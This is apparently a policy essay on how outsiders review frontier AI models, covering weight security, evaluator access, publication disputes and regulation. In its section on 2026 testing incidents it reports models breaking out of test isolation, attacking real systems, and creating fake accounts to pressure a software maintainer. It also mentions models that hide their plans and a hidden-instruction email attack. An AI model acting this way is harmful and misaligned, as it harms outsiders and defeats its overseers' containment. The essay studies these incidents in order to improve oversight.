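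The thief also avoids the developer's filters, which run on the developer's servers. The stolen weights still contain the model's safety training, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for its most capable models, warns that anyone with the weights may be able to remove that training.

The developer also can't see what thieves do with a stolen copy on their own machines. It can spot misuse on its own service, though. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), for example, describes groups that the company saw misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

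A developer cannot take back a model once it has leaked. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Meta could stop handing out copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already downloaded.

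Know-how can be worth more than weights in the long run. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can use a stolen training method to improve every later model they build, even after stolen weights have become outdated. But using the method requires chips, data and skilled engineers, so stolen weights are the more immediate danger.

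### What each extra custodian adds

Each custodian who holds a copy of the weights adds to the chance of a leak. Nobody knows how large that chance is, but suppose each custodian has a 1% chance per year of having its copy stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99^n, where n is the number of custodians multiplied by the number of years.

| | Over one year | Over 30 years |
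|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 1% | 26% |
| Ten custodians | 10% | 95% |

A patented microbe must be stored for at least 30 years. To keep the total risk from ten custodians below 5% over that time, each custodian's yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.017%, or roughly one in 6,000.

The losses would not be independent. If all ten custodians used the same storage software, one flaw could expose them all in the same year, and the chance of at least one leak over 30 years would be lower than 95%. But a determined thief would look for the weakest of the ten, so one careless custodian could affect the risk more than the other nine combined.

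The developer's own copies are also at risk, probably more so, because staff and customers use them every day. A custodian can keep an encrypted copy offline and split the key among several organisations. If the yearly risk is 5% for the developer and 1% for the custodian, adding the custodian raises the total to about 6%.

A supporter of deposits could also reply that a leak does less harm when the model is old. The 95% figure counts a leak in year 29 the same as one in the first month, although by year 29 anyone might be able to download a far better model. Google accepts a version of this argument, saying that stronger security brings limited benefit when a model can do little more than public models with weaker security.

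This greatly changes the calculation. With the 93-day gap on the index where the best open-weight model was that far behind, ten custodians would have only about a 2.5% chance of losing a model before open models caught up. With the six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity, the chance would be about 5%.

I find this reply mostly convincing, but the relevant gap is the one in the most dangerous field, not on a general index. It must also be measured against models anyone can download, because the maker of a closed model can still filter requests and ban users. Models companies keep for internal use may be further ahead, and the gap could widen. Personal information a model has memorised may stay sensitive for decades.

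A government could reduce the risk by letting the developer keep the only copies until open models catch up. But investigators would then depend on the developer, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, during the months when they were most likely to need the model. Giving a copy to one well-guarded custodian from the start seems better than leaving the only copies with the developer or giving copies to ten custodians.

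### How well developers protect weights

Most discussions of weight security use the five levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., RAND, 2024). Each level describes the strongest attack that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
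| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group, or an insider with fewer resources | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking group | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years | Up to $1 billion |

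The newest standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), covers the highest security level. Published in March and updated in June, it lists 43 security measures in ten groups. It adapts a US government catalogue of security controls to AI data centres and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which companies have to plan years ahead. No frontier developer appears to have reached SL5 yet, since even current best practice at these companies falls short of it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

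Developers reveal little about which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few might have begun on SL4, but said that nobody had stated this publicly.

Google publishes the security levels it recommends, which depend on what a model can do. It recommends "2+" (SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals) for a model that gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for one that could, at a similar cost, replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities.

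Google doesn't bind itself to these levels. It can accept weaker security if that matches what others apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. If every company sets its security by what its rivals do, none of them has to improve. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety plans, complained that an earlier version of the framework gave no details that would make Google's security plans credible.

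Google's reason for recommending only 2+ for biological weapons also seems incomplete. Google argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more capable group could steal the model and publish it for anyone to use.

AI Lab Watch also quotes Anthropic's claim that its own standard protects it against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Since then, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) has described a company-wide effort, begun in April, to strengthen its defences. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to work on security, reliability and privacy. These steps are sensible, but outsiders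 can't tell from them which kind of attacker Anthropic could now stop.

A custodian of deposited models should be at least as secure as the developer, or thieves will target the custodian instead. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much security that would require. An auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could find out, but only with access to the developer's security systems.

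### The RUSI taskforce's map of risks

Most reviewers never receive a copy of the weights, so the risks they create are more varied. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce to map these risks. The taskforce consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and AI company staff, and held three workshops in late 2025. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published the results, which divide the risks into seven categories.

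| Risk | What happens | RUSI's example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or imitating the model | OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the methods to build a similar model | US charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model or its safety controls | WormGPT, which its creator claimed to have made by fine-tuning an open model on malware data |
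| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model | An email with hidden instructions that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | The LLaMA leak |
| Credential compromise | An attacker uses a reviewer's login details | The theft of access tokens from a chatbot supplier to reach its customers' data |
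| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended | A contractor's folder of instructions for work on Anthropic's models, left open to the public |

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven.

The categories are a useful checklist, but the examples are weak evidence of how often reviews go wrong. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the examples don't necessarily come from outside evaluations, and only the LLaMA leak clearly began with giving researchers access to a model. The contractor's open folder looks more like an accidental exposure than a case of access persistence.

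The taskforce then set seven types of access against these risks and rated most of the combinations. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access. A medium rating means that the access helps noticeably, and a low one that it helps only a little or indirectly. Three of the ratings show how much the risk varies:

| Type of access | Risk | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
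| Reading the model's internals | Model theft | High | Someone could copy the weights directly |
| Sending prompts and seeing replies | Model theft | Medium | Someone could train an imitation on the replies |
| Sending prompts and seeing replies | Accidental exposure | Low | The reviewer has little to reveal except weaknesses found in testing |

The ratings describe how much an attacker would gain from access, not how likely an attack is. They are expert judgements that draw on published research and known incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and want people to revise them as real data comes in. Google supported the project and has an interest in how dangerous outside access looks, but Hurel and colleagues argue for securing access rather than refusing it.

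Some of the access types are too broad to use in deciding what access a reviewer should get. "Reading the model's internals", for example, covers both activations and weights. A reviewer who sends a program to the developer's servers and gets back one figure about the activations can't steal the model, so the high theft risk rating for this access type shouldn't apply to that arrangement.

The taskforce found that permission to change a model's internals was the riskiest type of access overall, partly because someone could plant a hidden fault. Such a fault would be serious in a model the public uses, but much less so in a temporary copy that the developer deletes after the review.

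The framework leaves out government regulators and the police, so it doesn't cover an investigator with a legal right to open a deposit. But an investigator who ran the model on the custodian's machines would create many of the same risks.

### Leaks short of theft

Outsiders can work out some of a model's design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that published test results, a model's outputs and its response speed can all give clues to its architecture. Hurel and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered part of a commercial language model's weights. The taskforce still rated prompt access as a low risk for reconstructing a developer's methods, which fits Charnock and colleagues' view that grey-box access is unlikely to create serious security problems.

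The dispute over distillation is much larger. A company can ask a rival's model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This may give it some of the same abilities for much less money, though it doesn't get the rival's weights.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported in November that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

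The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The American complaint is mainly about distilling without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing products.

This dispute is a weak reason to refuse safety reviewers ordinary access, because a company that wants to distil a model can pose as one customer or thousands, and a reviewer's few thousand prompts would add little. It is a better reason to be careful with log-probabilities and unedited reasoning, which can make each reply more useful for training an imitation. A developer can limit how many of these a reviewer collects and require the reviewer to delete them afterwards.

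People can also carry knowledge from one company to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how training methods might leak, and the experts worried most about people. Some valuable ideas fit into a few sentences, so an employee could give one away at a party or on an overheard phone call. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

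Evaluators often work with several competitors and could pass secrets between them, but a company's own researchers usually know far more and can also leave for a rival. An evaluator checking whether a model hides its abilities may need its activations, but probably doesn't need the recipe for training the next model.

Stronger security would make some reviews harder. RAND's main defence against leaks is to divide sensitive work into compartments and limit who can enter each one. At its highest level of protection, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so a single auditor could not examine the whole company. An audit team might send different members into different compartments and have them share only their conclusions, but it could miss problems that show up only when somebody puts the details together.

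### Harm to outsiders during testing

The evaluation incidents of 2026 involved a different danger. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so evaluators could measure their full abilities. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

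Anthropic found these incidents after OpenAI's disclosure about its own agents prompted it to look. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to a follow-up letter published by US Rep. Casar's office. The letter complains that Anthropic had not fully answered which models and dates the review covered, or whether it could now rule out other incidents.

In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, evaluators deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to the institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that the model acted on real targets in ten of 122 runs. It also notes that Anthropic's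 safety policy has no formal risk rating for cyberattacks, even though they drove many of the changes in the report.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It has since resumed them, and now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

- Run tests in a secure, isolated environment with no internet access by default, and check the settings before each evaluation.
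- Have the model look for ways out of the environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task is possible to solve.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not do, as instructions.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and stop it if it goes out of bounds.

Checking the settings is probably the most valuable of these. Anthropic examined its recent tests and found several wrong settings that models had taken advantage of, but no case of a model breaking out of the standard isolation tools. Isolation can also fail when the settings are right, as when OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

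Some evidence also supports making sure that tasks are solvable. Anthropic says that models often look for other routes when they can't complete a task, and METR thought that impossible tasks had contributed to the OpenAI incident.

The evidence for relying on prompts is weaker. When the UK institute replayed its scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often. Anthropic instead asks for a direct instruction, such as "You should not access the internet". That may work better, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on it alone.

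To monitor a model's reasoning, evaluators need access to it, which ordinary customers may not get in full. A developer that withheld the reasoning to protect trade secrets would make the test more dangerous for everyone else. Evaluators also learn less about how a model behaves with internet access if they test it without that access. Anthropic allows exceptions to isolation, but only after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

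### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for every risk in their taxonomy except model manipulation. Many of these safeguards have long been standard in other industries, but there is still little data on how well they work in reviews of frontier AI.

| Safeguard | Main risks it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
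| On-site rooms and systems that block copying | Theft, accidental exposure | The LLaMA leak shows the danger of handing out copies, but nobody has measured how much these rooms help |
| Access that expires automatically | Stolen logins, access that continues too long | Common practice in cybersecurity, but no data from AI reviews |
| Logs of what reviewers and models do | Most risks, usually after the event | Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing past test runs |
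| Separated duties | Theft or mistakes by one person | Expert judgement |
| Isolated tests with live monitoring | Harm to outsiders | Strong reasons from the 2026 incidents, but little evidence yet that the new practices prevent more |

An on-site room is the best choice when a reviewer needs to see weights or detailed training records, because the reviewer works on the developer's machines and leaves without any files. METR's embedded researcher and the team that studied OpenAI's agents both did useful work at the companies' offices, so the arrangement is practical. A secure enclave could offer some of the same protection when a reviewer has to work elsewhere, though neither is needed for ordinary prompts.

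Time limits work best when they apply to the login rather than the review. A password that expires every Friday but is easy to renew protects the company if the reviewer forgets to close the account. Ending the whole review after a week also reduces the risk, but it leaves the reviewer too little time.

Separating duties means the same person cannot approve a request, open the files and also check the log. For the security level meant to stop leading state hacking groups, RAND recommends requiring two people for access to the most sensitive material. It also recommends compulsory holidays and job rotation, because irregularities are often discovered when somebody else takes over. A custodian could separate duties by having one organisation approve investigators and another unlock the model.

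Companies also have to vet the people they give access to. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the roughly 50,000 people who used its contractor platforms while the biological-weapons filters were off. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even people trying to make known chemical or biological weapons, according to the company's report, which The Next Web quotes. A few dozen embedded evaluators would be much easier to vet.

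If a developer can read a log of every prompt the reviewer sends, it can see what the reviewer suspects and which questions are likely to come next. It could then train the model to pass those tests, or prepare its defence before the reviewer has finished. An independent organisation could keep the detailed log and show it to the developer only after the review, or earlier if there were signs of theft or an attack on outsiders.

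## Who decides what reviewers may see and publish

Developers and reviewers usually agree by contract on who keeps the log of a review. The same contracts cover more important matters, such as which models reviewers can test, which employees they can question, and what they can publish. Few laws set these terms. A reviewer who objects to a developer's conditions can turn down the job, but then the public learns nothing from that reviewer.

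### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

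Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

The companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides have discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and barring evaluators from working at two companies would make it harder to share the few who are qualified.

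An evaluator's finding about risk may also be a trade secret. Reuters quotes a person with knowledge of past reviews as saying that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, evaluators might discover that a model hides its plans because the developer rewarded it for reasoning that looked tidy. The training method caused the problem, but it is also commercially valuable. If the developer removes the method from the report, readers will still learn that this model hides its plans, but not that other models trained the same way might too.

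Stan reports that both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while firms still getting to know its models need its approval for their reports. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally cuts only confidential details, and that evaluators are free to tell readers if the cuts were large. Both companies therefore acknowledge keeping some control, and the disagreement is mostly about how much.

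### What the first contracts allow

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks studying OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the main terms:

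- OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models.
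- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

The redaction term is broad because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. The ban on publishing about internal models is even more serious. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, so a report under these terms would have had to leave out most of what happened.

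Apollo Research negotiated somewhat better protection. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

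Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule sensibly guards against rumours and misunderstandings. But if OpenAI will not confirm an employee's true warning, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Many safety researchers thought these terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI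 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic went further on access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. There is an early sign that METR can nevertheless publish uncomfortable results. In November, it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, and NPR reports that the assessment worried people in the field.

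### Who can force a developer to open a model

All of this access is voluntary. A developer that signs a contract this year could decline to renew it next year, so it matters whether anyone has a legal right to examine the model as well as documents about it.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Enforceable from August 2026 | Documents and information, to the European Commission |
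| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Enforceable from August 2026 | The model itself, to the Commission or experts it appoints |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Appropriate access, to outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published documents and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Published documents and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | The same, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |
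| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Evaluation by a new federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Evaluation, and approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluation by government staff inside the company |

The EU has the clearest power over the model itself. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

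For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

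Under the Act, the Commission could enforce these powers only from 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to go on. The practical rules matter a great deal because Article 92 does not specify how deep the access must be. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that by May 2025 the Commission was preparing secondary legislation on how evaluators should conduct their tests.

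Article 92 also has gaps. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so an internal research model like the one in the Hugging Face attack may fall outside it. And the Commission cannot evaluate a model that the developer has deleted.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with enough access, information and time to do the job. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. But the companies choose the evaluators themselves, and signing is voluntary. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

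The American state laws are mainly about documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them with the EU rules and finds that nearly all require a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. They differ on outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring it but dropped the idea, and developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

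Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to do so. An audit could consist mostly of checking records against the company's safety framework, so its value for studying a model will depend on whether the auditor can insist on running the model.

The penalties are also much smaller than in Europe. Under New York's RAISE Act, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to The Paypers. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes.

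Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, the closest of the three to METR's access at Anthropic, but most of that act's measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three proposals is law.

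### The US government's pre-release review

Even without these bills, the federal government already tests some models before release, through the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tech Policy Press points out that these are voluntary, so CAISSI depends on companies' cooperation.

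Officials became more interested in such tests after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for pre-release review, and officials finished it on 1 August. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government gets a 30-day window, after officials dropped an earlier plan for a mandatory 90 days.

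The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out.

Critics on the left and right object to this for different reasons. Semafor reports that companies may not volunteer for a review if they can't see its rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". More than 25 organisations signed a letter arguing that the government has a basic duty to publish how the process works (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

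Thierer's description is somewhat convincing because the government has shown that it can stop a release. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reports that this effectively took both off the market until Anthropic and the government had strengthened the models' security. A company would reasonably take this into account when deciding whether to join a voluntary review.

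The White House has not clearly explained the secrecy. It has a good reason to keep the tests private, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them, and a list of the tasks that most worry officials might give attackers ideas. But critics are mainly asking for the rules. Without revealing the tests, the government could publish which models it reviews, who makes the decision, what happens if a model does badly and how a company can object.

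Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under freedom-of-information law to obtain the framework. In September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had redacted nearly all of their substance. The pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer on the case, argued that secret criteria invite corruption and mistakes, and said the group would continue the lawsuit.

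There are also doubts about the testers' independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two former government officials as saying that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

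The same story describes the centre as weak. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its findings about models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring it more money and influence, but critics worry that officials could soften its findings to suit the AI industry. Nobody has produced evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check because the centre no longer publishes its findings.

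### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The main argument for letting developers choose reviewers is that they can do it now, without a new law. They also know which organisations have the right skills, and they have good reason to vet anyone who works near their models' weights. Anthropic looks for evaluators with expertise in testing frontier models and no shares in the company under review.

The most obvious threat to reviewers' independence is payment from the companies they review. The Next Web reported in September that Anthropic was paying Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, to evaluate it, while acknowledging that evaluation should not work this way. METR and Transluce avoid fees from the companies they review but let them cover the computing costs. Other ties can matter too, since an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it. Mowshowitz cites a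 report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused.

Government examiners wouldn't depend on a developer for their next contract. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that they do all the examinations at first, because there isn't yet a healthy market in private auditors. One team would test models, and another would continuously check companies' safety practices, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do at the largest banks. The examiners would need far more money than CAISI has, and protection from officials who want American companies to win the AI race.

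ARI would bring in private reviewers later, if enough good ones emerge. In the second phase, for each type of risk, the developer would pick one accredited reviewer and the government would also do its own examination. In the third, the developer would pick one reviewer and the government would assign another. Two reviews of the same thing would make a lenient reviewer easier to spot. The government would still do some examinations itself, partly to stay capable of checking the private reviewers' work.

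An independent body could instead assign reviewers and pay them from a common fund, so that no company would directly pay its own reviewers. If five developers each contributed $20 million a year, the fund would have ten times CAISSI's budget. This seems the best arrangement in the long run, although developers should keep the right to object to a particular person on security grounds.

### Who decides on redactions

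A developer is best placed to notice when a harmless-looking sentence reveals a training method, and it will suffer most of the harm if a secret gets out. These are good reasons to let it see a draft and propose cuts, but not to let it make the final decision, because a company can sincerely mistake an embarrassing passage for a commercially sensitive one.

The reviewer is better placed to know how much a redaction matters to the conclusion. One small test of this came when Anthropic gave METR the complete version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR then publicly assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and said whether it agreed with the reasons for them. This gave readers a reviewer's opinion of redactions they could not check themselves.

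Government is the natural judge when publication could endanger the public. A reviewer may not know, for example, that a detail about how a model helped with a pathogen is the missing part of a threat that already worries intelligence agencies. But governments also tend to withhold too much, and the 132 pages are some evidence of this.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their own safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The same rule would work well for outside reviews, because a company is less likely to make frivolous cuts if it has to give a reason for each one and knows that a court might later read the original.

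A list of permitted reasons for redaction would also help. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives three reasons for evaluators to withhold sensitive details, none of them commercial: publishing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test for future use. A complete ban on commercial redactions would probably go too far, because companies would show reviewers less. But "non-public information" is too broad a category, and a term limited to trade secrets the company can identify would be fairer.

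### Who hears appeals

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight body. It can also go directly to the committee.

An internal committee can act within days, understands the technology, and can read everything without creating a new security risk. It could also overrule a manager who was only trying to avoid embarrassment. But its members serve on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, so they are a poor choice to decide whether a finding that could hurt OpenAI should become public.

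Courts are more independent and can force a company to comply. Judges often read trade secrets in private before deciding whether to release them. But an ordinary lawsuit can take years, and by then the model will be obsolete. ARI's blueprint shows how a law could speed up the most urgent decisions. Under it, a government order to halt a dangerous model would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would then have to rule quickly.

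Disputes over publication could go to an independent arbitrator, chosen before the review starts and cleared to read confidential material. The parties would also have to agree on what happens while the arbitrator decides. If the reviewer can publish everything immediately, winning the dispute would not help the company, because a published trade secret can't be made secret again. But the company benefits from delay if the whole report has to wait. The reviewer could instead publish on time, mark where disputed passages were removed, and restore them if it wins. A two-week limit on the arbitrator's decision would be long enough for most disputes over a few paragraphs.

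### What the public should always learn

Developers can fairly ask for some time to fix problems before reviewers publish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include this chance. Security researchers have long given software companies similar notice, often 90 days, because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. After the deadline, researchers can usually publish even if the company has not fixed the flaw. Reviews of AI models need a deadline too, but reviewers should be able to publish findings that do not help attackers without waiting for it.

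Some of what a government learns should stay confidential. ARI wants developers to file private quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and the government to publish only a combined annual summary. Companies would probably be franker in private, and officials could still act on what they learned. But this works only if the public trusts the officials. Trahan has argued for putting oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than inside the national security apparatus (Nolan, 2026).

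Independent reviewers care most about telling readers the limits of their work. Transluce will record the conditions of its review using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI could not redact the scope and terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry. Such details reveal almost nothing a competitor could use, so there is little reason to make their disclosure negotiable.

The public should also learn that a review took place. Suppose ten reviews begin, three find serious problems, and companies stop two of those three reports from appearing. Readers see eight reports, one of them unfavourable, and conclude that about one in eight reviews finds serious problems, when the true figure is three in ten. Medical researchers deal with this by registering clinical trials before they start, so that others can notice when results never appear. Developers and reviewers could register reviews in the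 same way.

A register entry could also list the safety claims to be tested. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each review around specific safety claims by the developer, which the reviewer tries to confirm or refute. If the claims were public from the start, a company could not quietly drop one that looked likely to be refuted. In the final report, the reviewer would then have to give a verdict on each claim, or say whether a lack of time, access or permission to publish had prevented one.
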